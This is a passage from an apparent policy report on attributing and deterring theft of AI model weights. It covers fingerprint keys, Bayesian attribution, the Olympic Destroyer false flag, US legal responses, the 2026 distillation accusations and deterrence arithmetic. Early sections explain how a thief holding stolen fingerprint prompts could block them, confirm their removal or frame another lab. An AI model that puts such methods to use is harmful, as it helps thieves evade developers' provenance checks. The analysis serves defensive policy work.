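
Fingerprint keys are much smaller than model weights, which run to terabytes. In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, each fingerprint had a 16-token prompt and a one-token answer. At four characters per token, all 24,576 fingerprints would fit in a file of about 1.7 megabytes. An intruder who needed days or months to smuggle out the weights could copy that file in seconds, probably without setting off any alarm for large transfers.

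A thief who had the prompts could block them one by one without changing the model's other answers. The thief could also check whether an attempt to remove the fingerprints worked, which removes much of the doubt described above. The list of amounts added for a last-layer watermark would be even more useful, because the thief could subtract them exactly. A developer that did not know its keys had been stolen might then test the stolen model, get no matches and conclude that the suspect was innocent.

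A thief could also use stolen keys to frame someone else, by training the same answers into another laboratory's open model and then publishing it or leaving it on a server for investigators to find. The developer's commitment would be genuine and the model would answer the secret prompts as expected, even though it was not a copy. The developer could discover this by comparing the model's weights with its own if it could get the file. If the model were available only through a service, the developer might accuse the wrong party.

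The simplest protection is to store the keys away from the weights, on an offline machine. The developer could also divide them among several people. If each of four people held 6,144 fingerprints, a thief who stole one share would leave 18,432 secret. However, the thief could use the stolen share to test whether an attempt at removal had worked. If none of those 6,144 still worked, the thief could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.05 per cent of similar fingerprints had survived, or about nine of the remaining 18,432. Dividing the keys is therefore more useful if each person holds a different kind of mark.

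Telling fewer people about the marks lowers the risk of a leak but can make the marks harder to use. Green and Long describe how the Pentagon restricts some programmes so tightly that even participants in classified war games have to take a capability on trust. One of them called it "magic pixie dust". If only two employees know that a model has secret prompts, the team investigating a suspicious foreign service may not know to ask for them.

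## From a matching model to a named thief

Suppose a developer tests a foreign company's model and becomes certain that it runs on stolen weights. The match shows that the weights originated with the developer, but not how the company got them. The company, or hackers working for it, may have broken into the developer's network. The company may have bought the weights from criminals, received them from one of the developer's employees, or downloaded a copy leaked online. Or an enemy of the company may have planted the weights on its servers.

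### Why the match favours none of them

Before the test, an investigator might give these five explanations probabilities of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, in that order. To update them using Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies each one by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. In all five explanations the company has the developer's weights, so a match is equally likely under each. Multiplying every figure by the same number and then scaling leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a break-in is still two and a half times as likely as a purchase.

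The condition of the copy can shift the odds a little. Suppose the trigger fingerprints would still work in 20 per cent of copies taken by a skilled intruder, and in 80 per cent of copies that a company casually downloaded from a leak. If they still work in this copy, the odds of a break-in over a leak fall from 5:1 to 5:4. Where the model turned up also matters, because a company that has sold access to it for a year can hardly claim that somebody planted it.

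### Evidence that separates the explanations

The table below shows how each of three other pieces of evidence, taken alone, would affect the starting figures. All the numbers are invented and rest on the simplifying assumption that outside hackers were behind any sale, leak or planting.

The first is a per-copy mark showing that the file came from a research cluster that staff can use but that has no internet connection. Finding this mark is assumed to be six times as likely if an employee supplied the file as under any other explanation.

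The second is a date. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. By comparing the suspect file with every checkpoint, the developer may find which one it started from. Suppose the developer kept the matching checkpoint only from 1 to 15 March, and the version that leaked online dates from June. Then the company cannot have got its copy from that leak.

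The third is a log showing that an outsider copied several terabytes from the developer's servers. Such a log is assumed to be 20 times as likely after a break-in as after an employee handed over the file.

| Explanation | Before and after the match | With the per-copy mark | With the checkpoint date | With the intrusion log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke in | 50% | 29% | 56% | 58% |
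| It bought the file from criminals | 20% | 11% | 22% | 23% |
| An employee supplied it | 15% | 51% | 17% | 1% |
| It downloaded a leak | 10% | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Somebody planted it | 5% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

(The date column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The per-copy mark makes an employee the leading suspect, but identifying which employee takes other evidence. The log almost rules out the staff, but a break-in by the company remains two and a half times as likely as a purchase, because both explanations involve a break-in. To tell which happened, investigators have to identify the intruder.

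They also have to combine evidence carefully. If only the research cluster ever held the March checkpoint, the mark and the date partly reflect the same fact, and multiplying by both would overstate the case against the staff. The five explanations also cover only how the file reached the company. Criminals who sold it, for example, might have bribed an employee to get it.

### How investigators trace an intrusion

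Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three layers. The technical layer concerns how the intruders got in and what they did. Investigators examine the malicious code, the servers that controlled it, the files the intruders searched for, and mistakes such as a reused username. They can also look at working hours. American prosecutors noted that a group of alleged Chinese military hackers kept to Shanghai business hours, switching off their systems overnight, at weekends and during lunch.

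On the operational layer, analysts combine these traces with other information and develop competing explanations of the attack. They ask what skills and preparation it required, whether it belongs to a longer campaign, and whether an insider helped. Rid and Buchanan advise investigators to consider an insider more likely when the attack needed hard-to-obtain proprietary knowledge, and never to rule one out at the outset. The strategic layer concerns who was responsible and why. At this stage, senior officials test the conclusions, sometimes by asking a second team to repeat the whole analysis.

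Uncertainty usually increases from one layer to the next. A log file can show how someone entered a network, but code rarely reveals a motive. Investigators therefore need a wide range of sources, which intelligence agencies call aperture. In 1998, American officials discovered a large series of intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. Investigators supplemented the traces in the hacked networks with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. These other sources, more than the network traces, allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

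Rid and Buchanan would probably object to the percentages in the table. They argue that nobody can reduce attribution to a calculation and warn that mathematical formality can hide a lack of insight. Their objection is fair if an investigator presents "58 per cent" to a minister as a measurement. The example is still useful for working out which evidence would distinguish two explanations. A real investigator would use ranges and check whether different starting figures change the ranking.

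In this scheme, a weight match is an unusual technical finding because investigators start with the stolen file and don't know how it was taken, whereas most investigations start in the victim's network and work outwards. A match is similar to finding shared code in two attacks. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, also wrote a later spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules and hardly anyone else had access to the code. Code that many hackers use would not have identified anyone. Likewise, a match helps more to identify the thief while few people have had access to the weights, and hardly at all once anyone can download a leaked copy.

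### A perfect match that was forged

On 9 February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers compared it with earlier malware and found similarities that suggested different culprits. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Intezer looked for reused code and found links to China, while the Russian company Kaspersky found apparent links to both North Korea and Russia.

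The North Korean link looked the strongest. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden record, called a Rich header, into most programs they build. It lists the tools used and the number of components each produced. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, Kaspersky called this a 100 per cent match and said no other file it knew of, clean or malicious, had the same pattern.

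Kaspersky's analysts then checked the header against the rest of the program, according to the company's blog, Securelist. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 was in use. The analysts concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from Lazarus malware. They also found another version of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack, with a genuine header. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

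The deception initially led several experts to blame North Korea, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns*. Five days after the attack, however, the intelligence company Recorded Future wrote in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that the code similarities had produced many leads but no conclusive attribution. It added that such a mixture of similarities might itself indicate a false flag, an operation disguised as someone else's.

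In October 2020, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which it said had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. British analysts judged the unit "almost certainly" responsible, which they define as a probability of at least 95 per cent. On the same day, the United States announced charges against six officers of the unit, two of whom it accused of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court has tested the allegations. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) thanks South Korean authorities, British intelligence, Google, Cisco and others for their help, a much wider range of sources than anyone had while studying the code alone.

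The forgers wanted the Lazarus match because chance could not explain it. Forgers pick features for that reason, so even a tiny false-alarm rate does not rule out a frame-up. This also applies to fingerprints in model weights.

In the earlier example, suppose the developer has the intrusion log and then learns that the intruder used servers already linked to the suspect company's hackers. If this clue is ten times as likely when those hackers broke in as under any other explanation, the probability that the company broke in rises from 58 to 93 per cent. But somebody framing the company would have arranged for the same clue. If the clue is as likely under framing as under a break-in by the company, the probability that the company broke in rises only to 86 per cent, and the probability that somebody planted the file rises from 6 to 9 per cent.

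### Faking a match between models

A Rich header is a short record that anyone with a sample of the malware can copy. Reproducing the weights of an unreleased model is far harder, because nobody can match billions of numbers from someone else's training run without a copy. If a direct comparison shows that the files match, the developer can be sure that a copy got out, whoever is responsible.

Someone who has a copy of the model can frame another organisation by putting it on that organisation's server. Transferring terabytes risks discovery, but planting only part of the file would be enough to produce a match. It would be much harder to fake signs that the organisation uses the model, such as engineers who work on it, computing bills and paying customers.

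Black-box matches are easier to fake or misread. A company might forward its customers' questions to the developer's paid service and return the answers as its own, so the secret prompts would get the set answers even though the company didn't have the weights. The developer can check for this by searching its records for the secret prompts arriving at the time of the test. This problem would not arise with an unreleased model that has no outside users. Someone who had stolen the secret prompts could also frame another party by training the answers into an unrelated model, but that model's intrinsic fingerprint would not match, much as the Rich header did not fit the rest of the program.

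*DistDNA* (2026), which presents a method for recognising models from their answers, cautions that similar answers are not enough to support a claim of copied weights. It calls for supporting documents or evidence from the weights, an honest measure of uncertainty, and a way for the accused to contest the finding. False attribution is a particular risk when the model's real source is not among the candidates. *AttnDiff*, whose test does use the model's internals, also recommends involving human auditors before anyone makes a legal accusation.

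Some of the details that help to separate the five explanations are easier to forge than others. The version is hard to fake because a thief with only the finished model cannot reconstruct an earlier checkpoint. Per-copy marks are easier to forge, since an employee who can read the developer's list of marks could write a colleague's mark onto the file. The traces around the weights are the easiest. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours easy to fake and language clues relatively easy, and intruders have tools for changing the timestamps in log files.

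### When the developer already knows of a break-in

Intruders often encrypt files before sending them out, so a log may show that they took a great deal of data but not what it was. A match establishes that the weights were among the files and that somebody is running them. It can also prompt a more thorough search for the culprit, because a competitor's use of a stolen model is obvious damage. Rid and Buchanan observe that companies and even government agencies may investigate an intrusion only partly, or not at all, if it did no obvious damage.

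The checkpoint date can connect the stolen file to a particular intrusion. If the developer recorded only one intrusion all year and it fell within the two weeks when the March checkpoint existed, an unrelated intrusion would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of falling in that period. With ten recorded intrusions at random times, the chance that at least one would fall in those two weeks is about 32 per cent, so the date would be much weaker evidence. The date is most useful to developers that suffer few intrusions or can rule out most of them, for example because the intruders never reached the servers that held the weights.

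The log and the match will sometimes point to different groups. If investigators trace the break-in to a state's hackers but find the model at a private company in the same country, they have reason to look for a connection between the two, although the company could have bought the file through an intermediary. If the same stolen checkpoint turns up at three companies, they may have a common supplier. The security company FireEye described such suppliers of hacking tools as "digital quartermasters" that provide the same software to several groups.

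### When the match is the first sign of theft

If no break-in was recorded, the developer may learn from the match that its weights were taken. Investigators can then use the checkpoint date to decide which weeks of logs to read, and a per-copy mark to decide which machines to examine. But some intrusions go unnoticed for more than a year, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days may have nothing left to search.

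If the logs exist and show nothing unusual, that is also evidence that an employee supplied the file, but its strength depends on what share of break-ins the logs would have recorded. Suppose they would have recorded four out of five, while an employee with legitimate access would have left no suspicious trace. In the example, the probability that an employee supplied the file rises from 15 to 47 per cent. If the logs would have recorded only one break-in in five, it rises to 18 per cent.

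A private developer can do little outside its own network to establish who took the file. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, because only they have enough other sources. An intelligence agency that knows about the match can search intercepted messages for references to the model, or ask its informants how the company got it. This is a much narrower task than looking for an unknown thief, though the agency may still find nothing.

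The suspect's reaction can also provide clues. After Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour. When Duqu's operators shut down, they left deleted files that investigators could recover, which revealed more about the operation. A company accused of using stolen weights might likewise withdraw the model or destroy records. Withdrawal alone is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that had bought the model innocently might also withdraw it on its lawyers' advice.

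Investigators can also state different parts of a finding with different degrees of confidence, as Rid and Buchanan recommend. In the September 2026 advisory on distillation, American agencies named six Chinese companies and, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, listed the models each had targeted. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies described the Chinese government only as "likely" aware. A developer that is certain of a match but has no other evidence could similarly state that the company with the matching model has its weights, that this company probably knows where they came from, and that the thief is unknown.

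## Indictments, sanctions and public accusations

A developer that finds its weights in a foreign company's model can publish the finding or sue, but only governments can impose the heavier penalties. A government can publicly accuse the culprit, protest to another government, charge people with crimes, freeze their assets or cut off exports to them. The response determines how much proof the government needs and how much of that proof it has to reveal. The table uses American law as an example.

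| Response | Legal basis | Proof required | Who must be persuaded | What must become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | None needed | No legal standard | Allies, companies and the public | Whatever the government chooses |
| Diplomatic protest | None needed | No legal standard | The other government, and allies whose support would help | Nothing |
| Indictment | Economic Espionage Act, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | A grand jury, then a trial jury | The charges, and at trial the evidence |
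| Financial sanctions | Emergency powers and orders that use them, Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Enough to support an official finding, which courts review leniently | Senior officials and the president | The target's name and a short reason |
| Export blacklisting | Export Administration Regulations | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts | A committee of officials | The target's name and a short reason |

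A public accusation works only if other people believe it. Publishing more evidence helps, but the government may lose a source by doing so. If it quotes an intercepted message, the senders will change how they communicate. A government can protest in private instead, and can show its allies evidence it would never publish. The accused government may already know whether the accusation is true, in which case better proof only makes a denial more embarrassing.

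### Criminal charges

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, and sets a longer maximum sentence if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. It also covers anyone who buys or receives the secret knowing it was stolen. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed model should qualify if the developer has taken such measures. Prosecutors can add hacking charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the thief broke into a computer.

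A match would help prove that a company has the secret, so it is more useful against a recipient than against an unknown thief. In the invented example with five explanations for a match, there is an 85 per cent chance that the company broke in, bought the file from criminals or got it from an employee. In all three cases the company would probably have known that the weights were stolen, so investigators could strongly suspect a crime without knowing which one. That might be enough to charge the company, but not to convict it. A foreign company that dealt only with foreign criminals might also argue that the act does not apply to what it did abroad.

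A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. At a trial, the defence can challenge the evidence, though judges may let prosecutors replace classified documents with summaries. A defendant who disputed a fingerprint test would have a good argument for seeing the prompts, the expected answers and the results on unrelated models. The developer would then have to decide whether a conviction was worth disclosing them.

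Prosecutors who charge foreign spies rarely bring them to trial. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced that a grand jury in Pittsburgh had indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army on charges of hacking into a steelworkers' union and five companies, including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa. The 31 counts included economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors published the officers' names, photographs and online aliases, along with technical details such as the Shanghai working hours described earlier.

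China called the charges fabricated, suspended a joint working group on cyber security and did not hand over the officers. None of them has stood trial in the United States, so the prosecutors have never had to prove their case to a trial jury or show the defence how they built it. The charges mainly limited where the officers could safely travel, because a country with an American extradition treaty might arrest them.

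Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* predicts the same difficulty with any charges against people in China over AI. Charges are a greater threat to a suspect inside the United States. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

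### Financial sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block foreigners' property after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015, uses this power against cyber attacks. Under the order, the Treasury can sanction people who steal trade secrets by hacking, and foreign companies that knowingly make commercial use of secrets stolen this way. The theft must also contribute to a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Sanctions freeze whatever the target owns in the United States and stop Americans from doing business with it.

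The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to report to Congress on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, by any means. The president must also impose sanctions on them, but can waive these. Just Security considers the Act a poor first choice against distillation, because a court might not regard a model's answers as trade secrets. There would be much less doubt about whether stolen weights qualify, since a closed developer does not give them to customers.

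Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that sanctions and export blacklistings rely on undisclosed records, which often include classified intelligence. These records hold up legally, but outsiders can't easily judge them. Officials could include a fingerprint match in such a record without anyone publishing the prompts used to find it. If they already had intercepted messages about the theft, they might not need a match.

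### The Entity List

American companies need a licence to supply goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department will probably refuse to grant one. According to Just Security, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A match between an organisation's model and stolen weights might meet that standard on its own, because officials would not have to establish who took the weights.

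The standard is low enough that politics often matters more than evidence. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025. The administration held the listings back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, which controls supplies of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. The evidence had already persuaded the officials who needed persuading, so a fingerprint match would have made little difference.

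Listed companies can also get around the restrictions. Just Security cites findings that some Chinese technology companies created unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, and notes that others rented computing power in Southeast Asia. It recommends listing offenders first and saving full financial sanctions for those that continue, partly because China might retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

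### What a public match would add

Most evidence about foreign spies loses value when a government publishes it, but a fingerprint match can be an exception. The developer can reveal a batch of secret prompts, the expected answers and the dated commitment that proves their age. Anyone who can query the suspect model can then check the result without putting an informant or wiretap at risk. Researchers in a neutral country could repeat the test and try the same prompts on unrelated models. Their findings might persuade people who would not trust an American agency's claim.

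Revealing fingerprint prompts so that outsiders can check an accusation works best if the thief has published the weights. Outsiders can then download the model and repeat the test as often as they like, and the thief can't block the prompts in copies that other people already have. If the thief only sells access, it can block the prompts as soon as the developer reveals them. Every later tester would then need new prompts, and the developer has a limited number.

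The accused can also withdraw the model, replace it with another, or close the accounts of anyone who looks like an investigator. Later testers would then fail to find the fingerprint, and the accused could claim the accuser had rigged the first test. Saved transcripts would not settle the dispute, because a model's answers normally carry no signature proving their source. Before accusing anyone, the developer would do better to have several independent laboratories run the test, each using an ordinary account and its own prompts.

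Repeated testing does not use up an intrinsic fingerprint. However, outsiders need the developer's original weights for the comparison, and the developer can't publish those without giving away the model. The developer could let an auditor compare the two sets of weights in private, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. It might instead publish a single layer. That could be enough, because the second test of Zhu and colleagues worked on single blocks of weights, though publishing it would reveal some of the model's design.

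Publishing a fingerprint match may expose a source if the stolen model never leaves a closed network. For example, a spy who ran the fingerprint prompts on a military computer would be in danger as soon as the thief learned of the result. A government that wants to blame a foreign intelligence service for the theft will usually need other evidence, much of which it can't publish.

### Distillation is a different offence

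No government has publicly shown that another state stole a frontier model's weights. The closest test of indictments, sanctions and public accusations is therefore the 2026 dispute between American and Chinese developers over distillation, which needs only a model's answers, not its weights.

Distillation is legally very different from stealing weights. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that a distiller does not break into the developer's systems and never sees the inside of the model. He considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law, because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. He writes that the case would be different if distillers obtained hidden reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. VOA has since reported that OpenAI said it disrupted an attempt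 to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

Hacking law fits some distillation campaigns better, but it also has limits. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, violating a website's terms of service is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts to regain access after the developer has cut it off could be a crime. Someone who breaks into a server and takes the weights cannot use *Van Buren* as a defence.

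### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

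All this evidence came from Anthropic's own service, which a thief running stolen weights would not need to use. A mark would therefore matter more in an accusation of weight theft than it did here.

In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation (Michigan Public, 2026). He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). President Trump was due to visit Beijing the following month, according to Axios. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable, but he announced no penalties.

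The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to publish a list of companies that carry out such campaigns, and would allow the president to sanction them. Just Security reports that on 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

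PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* reports that Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million interactions, made between 22 April and 5 June, to Alibaba. That is almost twice the total for the three companies Anthropic had named in February.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that American trade officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that was theft, but made no concrete commitments.

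Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote publicly on 23 July that if Chinese companies crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Four days later, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

### The advisory of 8 September

The NSA, the FBI and CISA made the most detailed official accusation on 8 September, in advisory AA26-251A. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

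SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' evidence, which included groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands or even millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies also described a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which resell access cheaply and make customers hard to trace, and central systems that route each request and remove identifying data. Neither SecureWorld nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* mentions any mark or fingerprint in a Chinese model.

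Account and traffic records are good evidence that somebody collected answers on a huge scale, but weaker evidence of what the collector did with them. The agencies went further and linked particular American models to particular Chinese ones, writing, for example, that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A trace of Claude in Kimi K3 could have independently supported that claim if the test also ruled out other teacher models.

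SecureWorld describes a single DeepSeek campaign that fed the training of R1 and V3 and had GPT-5 among its targets. Release dates can be checked without a mark, and they give reason to treat at least one part of this account with care. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so its answers can only have gone into later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The case against the Chinese government was weaker than that against the companies. SecureWorld finds no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns, and treats the claim that Beijing probably knew about them as an inference. CyberScoop says China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice. American officials could make that accusation publicly without meeting any legal standard, but they would need evidence of what a particular Chinese official did to charge that person.

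### Denials and admissions

According to VOA, Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Account records cannot show whether that is true, because Moonshot could have collected millions of answers even if most of the improvement came from its own engineers' work.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told The Straits Times that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Even a clear trace of distillation in a model would not show who was right, because tests for a trace can identify where some of the training data came from but not how much it helped.

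Some Chinese researchers had described their use of American models openly, according to the same report, which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. Outsiders can check admissions like these more easily than any fingerprint. But these admissions concern academic and industrial projects that researchers chose to publish, so they do not prove the covert campaigns the agencies alleged.

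### What the United States did next

The penalties Bessent had threatened did not follow quickly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department had already listed Z.AI in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

In November the government did impose new restrictions on Chinese AI companies, but these concerned chips and computing power.

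| Date | Measure | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| During 2026 | American developers close accounts, hide reasoning and share information about suspicious traffic | Distillation |
| 8 September | Agencies name six companies and advise developers to quietly give suspected distillers worse answers | Distillation |
| 19 November | A Commerce Department rule requires licences for some overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power | Access to chips |
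| 23 November | The department adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Diversion of chips |
| 1 December | Guidance gives some existing data-centre operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue | Access to chips |

One of the companies listed on 23 November was Apex Enterprise Solutions, which CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* identifies as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The official reason was a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, not the distillation that the agencies had accused Alibaba of two months earlier. The department did not claim that any diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the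 decision.

The developers' own defences may have had more effect on distillation than the government's accusations. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. An anonymous source partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new computing rule could push the release to 2027. Another source said Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

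These are forecasts and explanations from people inside the industry, and safeguards against distillation overlap with limits on computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards matter sooner, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model they have already trained. He expects the computing limits to have a major effect on the long training runs that produce a new flagship model. No indictment, financial sanction or Entity List entry over distillation had become public by early December.

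## Whether the prospect of attribution deters states

Penalties deter a state from theft only if it expects to face them. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) describes deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe it will harm them more than it benefits them. A defender can do this by denial, which makes an attempt look futile or too much work, or by punishment, which makes even a successful attempt look likely to bring penalties that outweigh the gain. Well-guarded servers deter by denial, even if the developer could never identify an intruder. A fingerprint doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights, so it deters theft mainly through the threat of punishment.

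### The chance of punishment

A state that weighs losses against gains will not steal a model if, by its own estimates, the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm from that punishment exceeds the gain from the theft. When punishment depends on a mark in the weights, the chance of punishment is the product of four probabilities: that the stolen model surfaces where its developer can test it, that the mark has survived, that investigators name the culprit, and that somebody then punishes the state.

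Suppose a state puts these probabilities at 10, 50, 60 and 50 per cent. The chance of punishment is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent, so the punishment would have to cost the state about 67 times the gain to deter the theft. If the stolen model were worth $100 million to the state, that would be $6.7 billion. The table shows how the results of this invented example change if some steps become certain.

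| Change to the estimates | Chance of punishment | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 67 |
| Investigators always name the culprit | 2.5% | 40 |
| The mark always survives | 3% | 33 |
| A named culprit always pays | 3% | 33 |
| All three of the above | 10% | 10 |
| Only surfacing becomes certain | 15% | 7 |

Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the product. The probability that the stolen model surfaces matters most here because it is the lowest and so can rise the most. Even a mark that nobody could remove would only halve the punishment needed to deter theft. The developer can improve the mark but has less control over whether the model surfaces, which is largely up to the thief.

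Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A careful state may release only copies from which it has tried to remove the marks, so marks would survive less often in released copies than in stolen copies generally. If they survived in only 20 per cent of released copies, the chance of punishment would fall to 0.6 per cent, and the loss from punishment would have to be about 167 times the gain to deter the state.

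### What a mark adds to other evidence

The mark's effect is only the amount by which it raises the chance of punishment. The calculation above instead counts every punishment that follows a match, even though logs or informants might have identified the thief without the mark.

Suppose other evidence alone would identify the thief in 20 per cent of thefts, and an identified thief is punished half the time. The chance of punishment without a mark is then 10 per cent. In the example, the mark identifies the thief in 3 per cent of thefts (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the two routes are independent, at least one identifies the thief in 22.4 per cent of thefts. The mark therefore raises the chance of punishment by 1.2 percentage points, to 11.2 per cent, and the punishment needed to deter theft falls from ten times the gain to about nine times.

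The routes probably overlap more than that, because a match alone does not identify the thief. Investigators still need the logs and informants, which might have been enough without the match. If they would have identified the thief from other evidence in four out of five cases where the mark succeeds, the mark adds only 0.3 points. It adds most when the developer is unaware of the theft, since the match then starts the investigation.

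### Valuable targets and reasons for restraint

In *Tipping the Scales*, Lindsay (2015) links attribution to the value of the target and argues, in a line that Nye quotes, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". A victim will spend more to find whoever attacked something vital, and risk more to punish them. Such an attack also tends to need a larger and longer operation, which leaves more traces. The many small intrusions that go unpunished are therefore poor evidence of what a state would risk against a major target.

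By this reasoning, a government would try hard to find out who stole a frontier model. But a more valuable model also gives the thief more to gain. If its value to the thief rose tenfold, deterrence would improve only if the expected punishment rose by more than that. Lindsay also expects a grey zone in which increasingly sophisticated attackers go after important targets, but not the most important ones. Model weights probably fall in this zone for now, because copying them destroys nothing and the victim may not notice.

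Nye argues that states can be deterred even when attribution is poor, partly because they have reasons for restraint besides the fear of punishment.

| Reason for restraint | Why a state might hold back | Does it depend on identifying the attacker? | What a mark could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | It expects a penalty | Yes | Evidence of a theft and of who has the weights |
| Denial | It expects to fail or to spend too much | No | Nothing against the theft itself |
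| Entanglement | The attack would damage something it relies on | No | Nothing |
| Norms | Breaking an accepted rule would hurt its reputation | To some degree | Evidence that outsiders can check |

In Nye's example of entanglement, the Chinese army urged its government in 2009 to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would be costly for China too, and the government sided with the bank. Entanglement offers little protection to weights, because a state can steal a copy without harming an economy it trades with.

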